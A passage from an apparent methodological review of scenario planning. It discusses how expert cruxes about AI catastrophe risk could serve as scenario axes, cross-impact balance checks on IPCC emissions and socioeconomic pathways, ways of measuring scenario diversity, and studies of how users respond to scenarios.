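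Later work helps explain the result but doesn't overturn it. Koçak and colleagues also found that disputes about existential risk from AI rest mainly on forecasts and beliefs about causes. Small shifts in belief are not limited to disputes about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

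Events also haven't shown which group to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

### What cruxes add to a workshop ranking

A scenario axis has to identify a difference between futures that matters. It doesn't have to settle the debate, so a crux can be a useful axis even if it closes only 5% of the gap, which is a poor result for anyone hoping to settle it. Conditional forecasts measure how much a difference matters more directly than a workshop's impact ranking does. A participant who gives two conditional forecasts specifies what regulation would affect and by how much, which one who only rates it "high impact" does not.

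Expert cruxes can show that a popular factor matters less than people assume. Economic growth and compulsory testing would both fit on a workshop's list of AI factors, but learning how either turned out wouldn't have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either camp. Growth and regulation could still be useful axes. These were ten-minute forecasts on narrow questions, and many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising. Both factors could also matter a lot for employment, which the study didn't cover.

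Like a Delphi survey, the method also leaves a written record of the reasoning behind an axis. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. A scenario team could do this with each camp's cruxes to see whether an axis still matters under different assumptions.

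The figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants twice how likely a catastrophe would be if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned camp's median forecast was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the one-hour version, below the camp's starting point of 25%. With more time to think, the camp treated the deaths as a reason to lower its forecast rather than raise it. With so few participants, the ranking of many of the questions could also be due to chance.

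*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a more basic objection. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so single probabilities are not always the best tool. As with Miss Julie's tennis bets, the same forecast can rest on much or little evidence, and neither measure reflects the difference. Experts' written reasons can help reveal it. Experts could also give probability ranges, which would show whether a crux still ranks highly at both ends.

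### When a crux makes a poor axis

Each camp's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is a reasonable crux, because they would probably do so in response to new evidence. But it would make a poor axis, because a change of mind among superforecasters would result from events in the world rather than cause a different future. A better axis would be the evidence that would convince them.

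Participants seem to have forecast what the world would be like if an event happened, not what the event would cause. Someone might therefore become more worried after governments pass strict AI laws, because alarming incidents probably led to them, while still thinking that the laws reduce the risk. A writer who took the forecast as a causal claim would wrongly show the laws increasing the risk.

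### When the best axis is not in dispute

A factor can also be an excellent axis without explaining any disagreement. Suppose two experts both think an international treaty on AI has a 50% chance of being adopted, and that catastrophe has a 2% chance with the treaty and an 18% chance without it. Both therefore put the overall risk at 10%. If nothing else they know of matters as much, the treaty makes a strong axis because it is both important and uncertain. But the experts agree about the risk now and will still agree once they learn whether the treaty is adopted, so it is not a crux between them and its value of discrimination is zero.

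This kind of shared uncertainty is common. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A team that looked only for disagreements could miss much of the uncertainty.

Advocates can reply that the treaty would rank highly on value of information, because either answer moves each expert by 8 points. This is a good reason to choose axes by that measure and use the gap between camps only as extra information. But the treaty can be ranked only if someone puts it on the list. A debate between opponents focuses on what they dispute, so the team should also ask each expert separately what they are most unsure about.

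A disputed factor can be a good axis even when learning the answer would increase disagreement. The study's one question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned camp's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the camps' ranges. Across both camps, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign of dangerous AI to come. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase disagreement by about 5%. A team could still use growth and control over AI as the two axes, which would let readers explore both interpretations.

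Cruxes also differ from axes because their scores multiply the size of a forecast change by the probability of the event that would cause it. The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed growing numbers of people in two events, but the question scored poorly because sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance of happening. A forecaster can reasonably ignore something so unlikely, but a scenario team that wants to prepare for surprises should consider it, so the team may prefer to look at the size of the change before weighting it by likelihood.

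### When a crux changes no decision

Experts can also disagree strongly about a question whose answer wouldn't change what anyone should do. Suppose a government would restrict AI development if the risk of catastrophe were above 8%. In the invented example, the concerned camp's estimate would move to 35% or 10%, depending on the answer to the crux, and the sceptical camp's to 5% or 0.6%. Both of the concerned camp's figures are above the threshold and both of the sceptical camp's are below it, so the answer would not change either camp's advice.

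Some of the real disagreement may matter little for policy. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high. An axis that explains why experts choose one figure over the other is of little practical use to someone who holds that view.

The best reply is to change the larger question, which doesn't have to be about extinction. A regulator could ask experts whether a licensing scheme would prevent serious accidents, then look for events that would change their answers. It could also state its threshold for acting and favour cruxes that would move forecasts across it. The axes would then suit that decision but, as in scenario discovery, might not suit others. Finding new cruxes for each decision would require a lot of work, since the search on just one question took 22 people two months.

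## Whether formal checking makes scenarios more consistent

Most of the evidence on consistency comes from studies that apply CIB to climate, energy or water scenarios. Some researchers re-scored scenarios that other people had written by intuition, while others used CIB from the start. Their results also show how strongly two attractive axes can depend on each other, a problem that affects cruxes as much as factors picked in a workshop.

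### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) describes how greenhouse gas emissions might develop over the 21st century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published it in 2000. Its writers chose two axes at a workshop in April 1997. One axis runs from a focus on economic growth (A) to a focus on the environment (B), and the other from a globalising world (1) to a more regional one (2). The four combinations became storylines called A1, A2, B1 and B2. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios. The IPCC calls the scenarios "equally valid" and assigns them no probabilities.

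The two axes did not specify where the world would get its energy. A1 had fossil-intensive, balanced and mostly non-fossil versions, all at the same corner of the matrix. According to the IPCC, the choice between these energy paths changed emissions at least as much as all the other driving forces did across the other scenarios. Energy technology would therefore have been a strong axis for studying emissions, though the workshop's axes may have served other purposes better.

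An analyst can re-score an intuitive scenario with CIB by identifying its factors, filling in a cross-impact matrix for them and running the usual calculation. Weimer-Jehle includes this kind of check in his book and uses the IPCC storylines as a case. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, found that the four SRES storylines varied widely in consistency, and that the set underrepresented carbon-intensive futures and omitted several fully consistent scenarios.

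Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier stage of this research. Some SRES scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional states. Schweizer concludes that the scenarios are not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends. This does not rule any of them out, since a world moving away from fossil fuels will be in a transitional state for decades.

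Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions that might exceed those in SRES, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the judgements. By contrast, the mostly non-fossil version of A1 became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. Its poor score therefore partly reflected a belief about how much policy can achieve, which a reader could reasonably dispute.

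It is also unclear how far the 1997 axes caused the shortage of carbon-intensive futures. The original A1 scenarios included two fossil-intensive groups, one based on coal and one on oil and gas. According to an IPCC footnote, the session that approved the report's summary in March 2000 merged them into one, leaving six groups in all. Better axes would not have prevented that merger. The same session chose an illustrative scenario from the merged group, so it may have made fossil-intensive futures more prominent even as it reduced their number.

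Schweizer offers one piece of evidence from outside CIB. Studies published between 2006 and 2008 found that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered, which fits the finding that carbon-intensive futures are highly consistent. But those studies appeared before Schweizer finished the analysis, so the match was not a prediction, and a few years of data are weak evidence about scenarios for a century. Emissions growth then slowed markedly in the 2010s, and even a perfectly consistent high-emissions future can be unlikely.

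### Axes that rise and fall together

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) succeeded the SRES scenarios. Their first axis is how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions ("challenges to mitigation"), and their second is how hard it would be to cope with a changed climate ("challenges to adaptation"). The framework specifies five pathways, one for each corner and one for the middle.

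While the climate community was still designing these pathways, Schweizer and a colleague used CIB to find out which combinations of social and economic trends could fill the five places, and published the results in 2014. They first asked 74 experts in an online survey which factors mattered most for each axis, and 25 answered in time. The most popular choices were income per person (84% of respondents), extreme poverty (76%), population (68%) and the quality of governance (52%). The researchers kept every factor that at least a quarter of respondents had picked. They also kept education (24%) because an earlier workshop had discussed it at length. This gave them 13 factors.

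Each of the 13 factors could follow a low, medium or high trend, so the matrix needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgements. Nineteen experts made them, each covering 108 to 216 in their own field. Experts who attended workshops completed 108 judgements in an hour or less.

The 13 factors have 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. The researchers kept the 1,000 with the lowest inconsistency scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, rather than only those with no inconsistency. The worst combinations scored 93 or more.

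They then placed the 1,000 combinations on the two official axes. They rated each factor's outcome as a low, medium or high challenge (1, 2 or 3) and averaged the ratings of seven factors for adaptation and five for mitigation. About 850 combinations fell on the diagonal, where the two challenges are both low, both medium or both high. Most of these were in the medium and high regions.

The experts' judgements imply that the two axes are not independent. Good governance, for example, helps countries educate people and raise farm output, which makes adaptation easier. It also helps them use energy more efficiently, which makes mitigation easier. A matrix that gives each corner one story would therefore make the mixed corners look more typical than these experts' beliefs imply.

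However, the figure of 850 in 1,000 makes the dependence look stronger than it is. An average of several factors tends towards the middle, and the middle region counts as part of the diagonal. Agricultural productivity also counts towards both axes, so the axes would be slightly correlated even if no factor influenced any other. If we ignored the experts' judgements and counted all 1.6 million combinations equally, with the same averages and boundaries, the middle region alone would hold about 44% of them and the whole diagonal roughly three-quarters. Selecting for consistency raised the diagonal's share from about 75% to 85% and cut the mixed corners' share from about 25% to 15%. This effect is real but much smaller than in the invented AI example, where two of the four cells were empty.

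The mixed corners still had members partly because some factors affect one axis more than the other. In the corner with low challenges to mitigation and high challenges to adaptation, innovation is strong and energy technology improves quickly, so emissions are easier to cut. But poor governance holds back farming, education and incomes, and leaves many people exposed to climate change. The researchers describe a divided world where innovation helps to cut emissions but does little for quality of life.

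The combinations in the opposite corner have fast population growth and good governance, but the researchers say that no particular logic justifies these trends. The combinations are grouped there because they fit none of the other regions. A team that had to fill all five places would therefore need to look harder for a causal story for this corner than for the other mixed one.

The share of mixed futures also depends on choices the researchers made after the experts had finished. Allowing inconsistency scores up to 9 admits combinations that a strict rule would reject. Giving some factors more weight produced more mixed cases. The researchers left coastal population out of the averages because it interacted little with the other factors, and including it moved combinations towards the corner where both challenges are high. They report that such choices can strongly affect which region a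 scenario falls into. So when an axis combines many factors, its dependence on another axis is partly a result of how researchers defined it.

Two dependent axes can still make a useful matrix if the writers know what could make them vary independently. Here the main candidate is governance, which was high where adaptation was easy and low where it was hard. Governance might have been a more informative axis than either of the official two, though less useful to climate modellers.

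### From consistent tables to consistent stories

CIB produces a table of outcomes, which someone has to turn into a story or into numbers for a model. A scenario can lose its consistency in that step. Kosow (2016), in *The best of both worlds?*, examined this problem in two projects that combined CIB with simulation. One was a demonstration for the German environment agency, in which CIB supplied shared assumptions for a group of environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other produced four full scenarios for water management in Lima, Peru, up to 2040.

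Kosow distinguishes four levels of consistency, and the Lima project did better on the first two than on the others.

| Level | Question | Result in Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | Do its parts fit together? | High by CIB's rule, except in one scenario |
| Within the set | Do all the scenarios assume the same influences between factors? | High, with the same exception |
| Between forms | Do the story and the numbers describe the same future? | Yes in general outline |
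| Between underlying models | Do the cross-impact matrix and the simulation assume the same influences? | Probably low |

The exception was deliberate. Near the end of the project, the team gave up the structure CIB had produced for one of the four scenarios so that the group of local participants would support the set, choosing acceptance by users over formal consistency.

The low result for the underlying models is more worrying for technical users. A story about Lima could assume that one development encourages another, while the simulator that calculated the city's water supply contained no such link. The story and the figures would appear to match but rest on different assumptions. Kosow found that avoiding this requires explicitly comparing the two models and probably changing both. The Lima team compared them only selectively, and nobody in the German project did so systematically.

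Kosow's other criterion is traceability, meaning whether people can follow how a scenario came about. In 32 interviews across the two projects, people found it easy to see which future developments the scenarios assumed. Outsiders and those without expertise in the method had more trouble understanding how the developments influenced each other, why each scenario had its particular mix of outcomes and why the set contained these scenarios and no others. Modellers inside the projects sometimes had the same difficulty. This weakens one of the main arguments for CIB, because although the matrix records every judgement, a reader who doesn't understand the calculation can't easily use the record to criticise a scenario.

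Kosow also reports unwelcome side effects. In Lima, CIB reduced the influence of the modellers and the scenario group, and in the German project it left little room for creativity. Most interviewees didn't think much about consistency or traceability, so they may have been judging the scenarios by more practical standards.

These case studies are good evidence about where consistency gets lost, but weaker evidence that CIB improves on the alternatives, because neither project was paired with a similar one that didn't use CIB. Kosow had to compare them with what other researchers had written about earlier projects that combined stories and simulations, which differed in topic, team and budget.

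### Grading a method by its own rule

A more basic weakness of the studies so far is that they grade CIB scenarios by the same consistency rule CIB uses to select them, so the scenarios are bound to do well. The high internal consistency Kosow found in the projects mainly confirmed that the teams had applied the method correctly.

The SRES comparison is less circular because the IPCC's writers did not use CIB, so their scenarios could have passed or failed its consistency check. But a poor score shows that the writers contradicted themselves if the judgements in the matrix are their own. Otherwise, it may show only that the writers and the people who filled in the matrix disagree about how the world works.

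In the invented AI example, the scenario with fast growth, strict regulation and few developers has an inconsistency score of 4 on the panel's judgements. It scores 0 on the critic's judgements, which differ from the panel's on only two questions. A workshop that shared the critic's views could write this scenario without contradicting itself, but the panel would still mark it as inconsistent.

In *Telling better stories*, a comment on the SRES study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) thinks CIB should be useful for building new climate scenarios and that even the best writing teams can benefit from it. But he makes a similar warning that the results depend on the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix, and that the formal procedure can hide this. Other scenario methods also depend on participants' worldviews, but a workshop's results look like opinions, so readers are less likely to mistake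 them for measurements.

Repeating the analysis with different experts can show how much the choice of experts matters. In the SSP study, the researchers had more than one expert for many of the factors, so they could split the judgements into two panels. Both panels' results put most of the consistent futures on the diagonal. Both also linked poor governance to high challenges to adaptation, and fast population growth and heavy energy use to high challenges to mitigation.

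The panels differed on innovation. The survey had treated a society's capacity to innovate as a factor in adaptation, but panel A's judgements linked it mainly to mitigation. The story of the divided world comes from that link, which did not appear in panel B's judgements. Both panels therefore support the part of the story about poor governance, but only panel A supports the part about one-sided innovation. A study with a single panel would have reported both parts with equal confidence.

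The agreement between the panels is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. The same researchers recruited both panels, which worked from the same list of factors, definitions and background data. Where only one expert had judged a factor, the panels presumably shared that expert's answers. A harder test would be to take the 1,000 combinations that score best on panel A's judgements and score them on panel B's. If they scored much better than randomly chosen combinations, they would at least be consistent according to people who had no part in selecting them.

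Circularity matters less when a team uses CIB to check whether its own axes depend on each other. The team then wants to know what its experts' beliefs imply, and the calculation shows this even if the beliefs are wrong.

### Looking for an independent measure

None of these studies tests whether CIB makes scenarios more consistent by a measure other than CIB itself. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, reviewed 13 reports on the use of CIB and sorted what researchers had said about its strengths and difficulties. Better consistency was among the most common reasons for choosing it. But most of these statements came from people who had used or studied the method, and the lead reviewer invented it. The review cites three case studies that compare CIB with intuitive logics, including the SRES one, as signs that CIB regularly finds futures that intuition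 overlooks. This concerns the range of futures CIB covers, and leaves open whether readers without a stake in CIB would find its scenarios more coherent.

More recent work still uses CIB to measure consistency. In *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, Song, Zhang and Lu apply it to scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality.

Simulation models could serve as an outside check, and many climate and energy projects already expect them to catch contradictions in stories. But a model can check only the parts of a story that it contains. It might show that a scenario's energy demand doesn't fit its economic growth, but it can't be used to test whether poor governance fits with rapid innovation if it includes neither. The factors that most need checking are often the ones that a team put into a story because no model covered them.

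Historical data provide an even more independent check. The IAMC's vetting rules check emissions and also flag scenarios whose coal production figures are inconsistent with historical values. Teams cannot pass such a test just by agreeing among themselves, but a scenario can start with the right amount of coal and then combine developments that make no sense together. Kosow left agreement with current knowledge out of the definition of consistency to avoid penalising scenarios that break with the past, but then found that this agreement mattered a good deal to the people who made and used the scenarios.

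The most direct test would use experts who had no part in making the scenarios as raters. Two groups could start from the same list of factors and each produce four scenarios, one group with CIB and the other by discussion. An editor would put all eight into the same format, and the experts would rate how well the parts of each scenario fit together, without knowing which method produced it. The organisers could add a few deliberately contradictory scenarios to check that the raters notice contradictions.

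CIB might not do better in such a test. Scenarios that satisfy one definition of consistency can fail another, and Kosow leaves open whether people perceive formally consistent scenarios as consistent. The raters might prefer a familiar story to a surprising one whose causes fit together better. It would therefore help to ask them which parts of a scenario clash and why, and to see whether they change their minds after reading the CIB group's reasons for its judgements.

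## Whether some methods produce more varied scenarios

Four scenarios can each be internally consistent and still describe nearly the same future. Critics often complain that workshops produce such sets, and several researchers have designed calculations to avoid them. Checking whether the critics are right, or whether the calculations help, requires a way to measure how varied a set is.

### Counting differences

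The simplest measure of the distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which they differ. Four scenarios form six pairs, so an analyst can calculate the mean of the six distances and find the smallest. The table shows both figures for four invented sets with five yes/no factors, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Set | Scenarios | Mean distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
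| Matrix with the other three factors fixed | 00000, 10000, 01000, 11000 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Two scenarios, each written twice | 00000, 00000, 11111, 11111 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Matrix in which each other factor follows an axis | 00000, 10101, 01010, 11111 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Set chosen for spread | 00000, 11100, 00111, 11011 | 3.33 | 3 |

No set of four scenarios can have a mean distance above 3.33 here, because a yes/no factor can separate at most four of the six pairs. The second set reaches that maximum even though half of its scenarios are redundant, so the smallest distance matters as well as the mean.

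The set chosen for spread is also a two-by-two matrix, since its first and fourth factors appear in all four combinations and could serve as the axes. A set with two axes can therefore still be varied. How varied it is depends on what the writers do with the other factors in each corner. They get the first set if they don't vary those factors, and the third if they let each one follow an axis. To get the fourth, they must give at least one factor the same outcome in diagonally opposite corners.

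Counting differences gives each one equal weight, however much it matters. Two AI scenarios that differ on office rents, university enrolment and the price of electricity are further apart on this measure than two that differ only on whether people keep control of AI. The count also depends on how finely the team divides its factors. If the team replaces "regulation" with licensing, liability and compulsory testing, two scenarios that used to differ on one factor may now differ on three, though neither future has changed. The measure also counts a difference between slow and moderate growth the same as one between slow and explosive growth.

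Analysts can weight the differences, but every weighting is a judgement. Seeve and Vilkkumaa give more weight to rare outcomes. In their squared distance, an outcome that appears in a tenth of the candidate scenarios counts five times as much as one that appears in half of them. This helps a team find unusual futures, but a rare outcome may not be important.

### Familiar futures

In *Scenario Archetypes*, Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012) found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and matched over 160 of them to six types from the Global Scenario Group, an international research team. In "Market Forces", free markets drive development, and in "Policy Reform", governments push it towards sustainability. Two others describe a change of values, one worldwide and the other in small, self-reliant communities. In "Fortress World", elites protect themselves from an impoverished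 majority, and in "Breakdown", social order collapses.

This is evidence that scenario writers keep returning to the same futures, but some of the similarity comes from studies that weren't independent. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that several of the later studies drew on the Group's work or involved its members, and that others used the same method or the same drivers. The researchers also started with the six types and looked for scenarios that fitted them, which makes a fit easier to find. Some scenarios fitted two types, such as the IPCC's A2 storyline, which appears under both "Fortress World" and "Breakdown".

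An older classification by Morita and colleagues provides a partial check. It sorted 124 scenarios from 1980 to 1999, many of which predate the Group. According to Hunt and colleagues, three of its four types closely match the Group's. The fourth, high-tech optimism, contained 21 scenarios and has no counterpart among the Group's six. Hunt and colleagues argue that technology is part of every future and doesn't need its own type. That may be reasonable for urban planning, their subject, but leaving out such a type would be a serious omission for AI.

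Sorting scenarios into broad types can also hide important differences. For example, the IPCC's A1 storyline counts as "Market Forces", although its versions had very different emissions. Counting recurring types therefore makes the scenarios seem more alike than they are in detail.

Each set of scenarios can be varied even when the same types recur across sets. If every team writes one market future, one reform future, one green future and one fortress, each team has four very different scenarios, but the field as a whole has only four ideas. This would explain why Carlsen and colleagues found relatively good diversity within six global sets even though the sets resembled one another. One report may therefore serve a reader well, but a second may not offer a new perspective.

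Some types are also more popular than others. Hunt and colleagues list about 30 names under "Market Forces" and only three under "Breakdown". They suggest this is because people would rather not consider a collapse possible, and because it is hard to test a policy in that setting. Workshops and research teams seem to neglect the worst futures, which are central to the debate about AI risk.

### What student groups kept choosing

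O'Brien looked for similar patterns in the factors themselves in a 2004 study of 15 years of scenario courses at Warwick Business School, with more than 1,000 participants. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin report in *Teaching scenario planning* that her students regularly emphasised economic factors, such as exchange rates, interest rates and British economic activity, and featured them prominently in their scenarios. Many groups wrote an optimistic or a pessimistic future. They favoured topics already in the news, such as terrorism, and assumed that conditions they had always known, such as peace, would continue. O'Brien judged the results predictable and somewhat narrow.

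The procedure was part of the cause. The students had started from four headings (political, economic, social and technological), and O'Brien later added others, including competition and regulation. She also had participants list factors individually before the group clustered them. She reported a richer and more diverse set of factors after these changes, and said that encouraging students to be more creative had made unchallenging themes less common.

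This comparison of two versions of a workshop is loose, because O'Brien changed several things at once and also judged the results, and different students took the later courses. It still gives some reason to think that better workshops can widen the range of factors without any calculation. MBA students are also a hard test of the method, because they usually know less about a case than the managers who would normally take part.

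Wright and colleagues doubt that headings of any kind produce many new insights. They prefer bringing in outsiders and clustering factors by cause and effect across headings. In their example, six students listed 81 factors for health and education in Sub-Saharan Africa and spent about an hour arranging them into eight clusters. Wright and colleagues found that this unfamiliar subject led to more research and more critical discussion of sources. However, the students still had to choose two of the eight clusters as axes, and a longer list of factors makes the scenarios more varied only if unusual factors survive the ranking.

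### How far the axes depend on the group

O'Brien's students attended the same business school, and many had similar experiences. A group with different experiences might converge just as strongly on other factors. In *How Personal Judgment Influences Scenario Development*, Metzger, Rounsevell and colleagues (2010) examined the influence of personal judgement on scenarios for rural Europe. They concluded that teams need to make such judgements explicit, especially when exploring the broad consequences of policies that may rest on political worldviews.

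Suppose two teams receive the same report on farm subsidies and must describe a future without them. One team expects competition to make farms larger and more efficient, and the other expects villages to empty. Both use the same axis and outcome, but their scenarios differ because they hold different beliefs about what subsidies do. Some of the variety between two published sets of scenarios may therefore come from their writers' politics rather than their methods.

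Small differences in a group can also change the axes. *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) describes an exercise in which participants distribute poker chips (25, for example) among the factors, and the two factors with the most chips become the axes. If the second and third factors receive six and five chips, moving one chip from the second to the third replaces one of the two axes, and the final diagram doesn't show that the choice was so close.

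Seeve cites a 2006 study by van 't Klooster and van Asselt, which followed professional futurists using the two-by-two matrix. Some participants complained that the criteria for choosing the axes were unclear, and others said the axes represented "a very classical scheme". The futurists also disagreed about what axes are for. Some thought the two key uncertainties were really "out there", while others treated the axes as scaffolding to remove once the scenarios could stand without them.

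These observations suggest two problems, and fixing one can worsen the other. If every group picks the same axes, the choice is reliable but may be conventional, whereas different choices give the field more variety but give a client less reason to trust any particular pair. To find out which problem is worse, a researcher could give 20 similar groups the same list of 20 factors and count how often they choose the same pair out of the 190 possible. Repeating the test with groups from other professions or political traditions would show how much the agreement depends on the participants' backgrounds.

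### Selecting for spread

Calculation can reduce the group's influence on the last step, the selection of a few scenarios from many candidates. Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, developed three approaches for selecting from scenarios that experts had already rated for consistency. One of them measures the distances between scenarios in a set. Tietje tried all three on a large case study from ETH, a Swiss university, and compared the selected scenarios to check whether the approaches agreed. Agreement would suggest that the choice doesn't depend on one formula, but it wouldn't show that the selected scenarios are more varied than a workshop's would have been.

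In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) start from a morphological analysis and search for the most diverse small set of scenarios. They designed the search to cope with uncertainty about how a team defines its factors and what its stakeholders would consider diverse. This addresses the problem of the team that splits regulation into three factors, a detail that shouldn't determine which scenarios are chosen. CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership, and its partners have used the resulting software for scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

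Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that maximising distances can leave out outcomes that participants considered relevant and plausible. If a factor has four outcomes and the set has three scenarios, at least one outcome must be missing, and a larger set can still repeat some outcomes and omit others. Their own method therefore requires every outcome to appear. In the three-factor electricity example, the four scenarios it selected also differ from one another on 2.67 factors on average, the most that any four could achieve with those factors.

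Distance and coverage both ignore what the user has to decide. A very diverse set might consist of four futures in which the same dam performs equally well. Scenario discovery describes in detail the futures in which a policy fails, but groups all the others together. In their 2016 paper on policy-relevant scenarios, Carlsen and colleagues combine the two criteria, diversity and policy failure, and apply them to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. They introduce the criteria one at a time, so a planner can see how each one changes the selection. A single combined score would not show whether a scenario was chosen because a policy fails in it or because it is unlike the others.

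### Consistency against spread

Those who put consistency first argue that a contradictory scenario can't help anyone prepare, however different it is from the rest, while those who put diversity first worry more about missing something. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* argues for diversity on the grounds that plans should be robust, and a plan tested only against futures close to business as usual hasn't been tested much.

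Most of the selection methods try to achieve both consistency and variety by first removing inconsistent combinations and then looking for spread among the rest. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's electricity example, which has 36 possible combinations of competitors, customer switching and digitalisation, can be used to check whether this narrows the set.

Pairs of the 36 combinations differ on 2.14 factors on average, and pairs of the six most consistent combinations differ on 2.33. By this measure, the filter made the candidates slightly more varied. Every outcome still appears at least once among the six.

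But the six remaining scenarios fall into two groups of three. In one group, digitalisation is gradual and switching is low or moderate. In the other, digitalisation is faster, switching is high, and the competitors are international companies or newcomers from other industries. Every scenario in one group differs from every scenario in the other on all three factors. Of the original 36 combinations, 28 mix outcomes from the two groups, and the filter removed all of them.

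The same thing happened in the invented AI example, where the two consistent scenarios were exact opposites. This kind of filter can leave a large average distance between scenarios while reducing several factors to a single axis. Nothing is lost if high switching requires faster digitalisation, because the missing mixtures are then impossible. But if the raters only found the mixtures unfamiliar, the filter has removed surprising scenarios that could happen.

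The cut-off also makes a big difference. The six surviving combinations score at least 2.33 on a scale that ends at 3. Lowering the cut-off to 2 adds seven more, five of which are mixtures. A team that reports only one cut-off may therefore make it seem that the experts ruled out futures they actually rated as fairly consistent.

A project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which prepares the country for disruptions, ran into this limit. Analysts filtered about a million combinations of ten factors down to the 10,000 most consistent. Four of these would have been enough to include every outcome of every factor. But the client wanted five scenarios, including some that combined outcomes in ways that might not occur in the 10,000. The team therefore chose the final set by hand, using a map that placed similar combinations near each other. The map's two dimensions captured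 only about 31% of the variation, and two of the chosen scenarios looked more similar on it than they were.

The AI example also shows that choosing more varied scenarios can mean accepting less consistent ones. Suppose a team wants four scenarios and accepts inconsistency scores of up to 2. Exactly four pass, and pairs of them differ on two factors on average, but some pairs differ on only one. Only two sets of four scenarios have every pair differing on at least two factors. Both sets include one scenario with a score of 4 and another with a score of 6, the worst in the table. The average difference is still two factors, so the team would accept two strongly inconsistent scenarios only to separate the closest pairs.

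That would not suit a company that needs four believable stories, but a regulator looking for overlooked dangers might accept it. A sensible compromise is to choose most of the scenarios from the consistent combinations, then add one inconsistent scenario and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. If that depends on a single disputed judgement, the scenario deserves more attention than its score alone would justify.

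A filter that removes combinations from the full list can still leave people with more varied scenarios than they would have written unaided. For instance, Schweizer and Kriegler's check of the IPCC storylines pointed to consistent, carbon-intensive futures that the writers had underrepresented.

### Comparisons on the same problem

Few of these studies apply rival methods to the same problem. The most direct comparison is in *Scenario search*, where Steinmann and colleagues tested their own technique against matrices and other methods. Tietje also applied several approaches to one case, but all were calculations devised by the same person. The river-basin study compares selection criteria on the same material and includes no workshop. Lord and colleagues' work with CGIAR and the Finnish project show that their methods are practical, but not that they produce more varied scenarios than a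 good facilitator would.

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* comes closer to testing human choices, because it applies a diversity measure to the IPCC's storylines and finds that they were not maximally diverse. But people who choose scenarios for several reasons at once will nearly always fall short of the maximum, so how far they fall short matters more than whether they do.

Random selection would make a better baseline. With five yes/no factors, four different scenarios drawn at random have an expected mean distance of 2.58, almost twice that of a matrix with the other three factors fixed. Scenarios chosen by calculation may therefore be more varied than those in such a matrix but no more varied than a random selection. Workshop scenarios should also be compared with random ones, counting every factor as the writers described it.

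The blind comparison suggested above for consistency could also measure variety, if the raters recorded each scenario's outcome on a longer list of factors that neither group had seen. This would also show whether variety was lost during writing, since four very different rows of a table can become four similar stories. Steinmann and colleagues noted in their 2024 work on clustering that little research evaluates scenarios after a method has generated them.

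## Whether users understand, decide or foresee better

Scenarios can be consistent and varied without helping the people who use them. Researchers have studied users and compared old scenarios with later events, but they have seldom tested one method of choosing scenarios against another. Most studies examine a single method or compare scenarios with another aid, such as a forecast.

### Workshop scenarios and model-derived scenarios

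Parker and colleagues came closest to comparing methods in their 2015 evaluation of scenario discovery, a method that looks for the conditions under which a policy fails. They ran two experiments on scenarios produced this way and interviewed experts about both qualitative and model-derived scenarios.

The experiments tested variants of scenario discovery but not workshop scenarios. One variant "rotates" the model's inputs, replacing them with weighted mixtures. A water agency might then get one condition on general dryness instead of separate conditions on rainfall and groundwater.

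Users preferred the extra accuracy and simplicity of rotation, but mainly when the mixed inputs were similar in concept. They would presumably have liked a mixture of rainfall and house prices less, even if it predicted shortages well. But people may prefer one way of describing a scenario and still decide just as well with another.

In the interviews, experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, the early stage when a team works out what its problem includes. They thought the model-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options.

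These are opinions about usefulness, and one of the researchers, Lempert, helped to develop scenario discovery. The finding that qualitative scenarios were easier to understand is more convincing because it doesn't favour his method.

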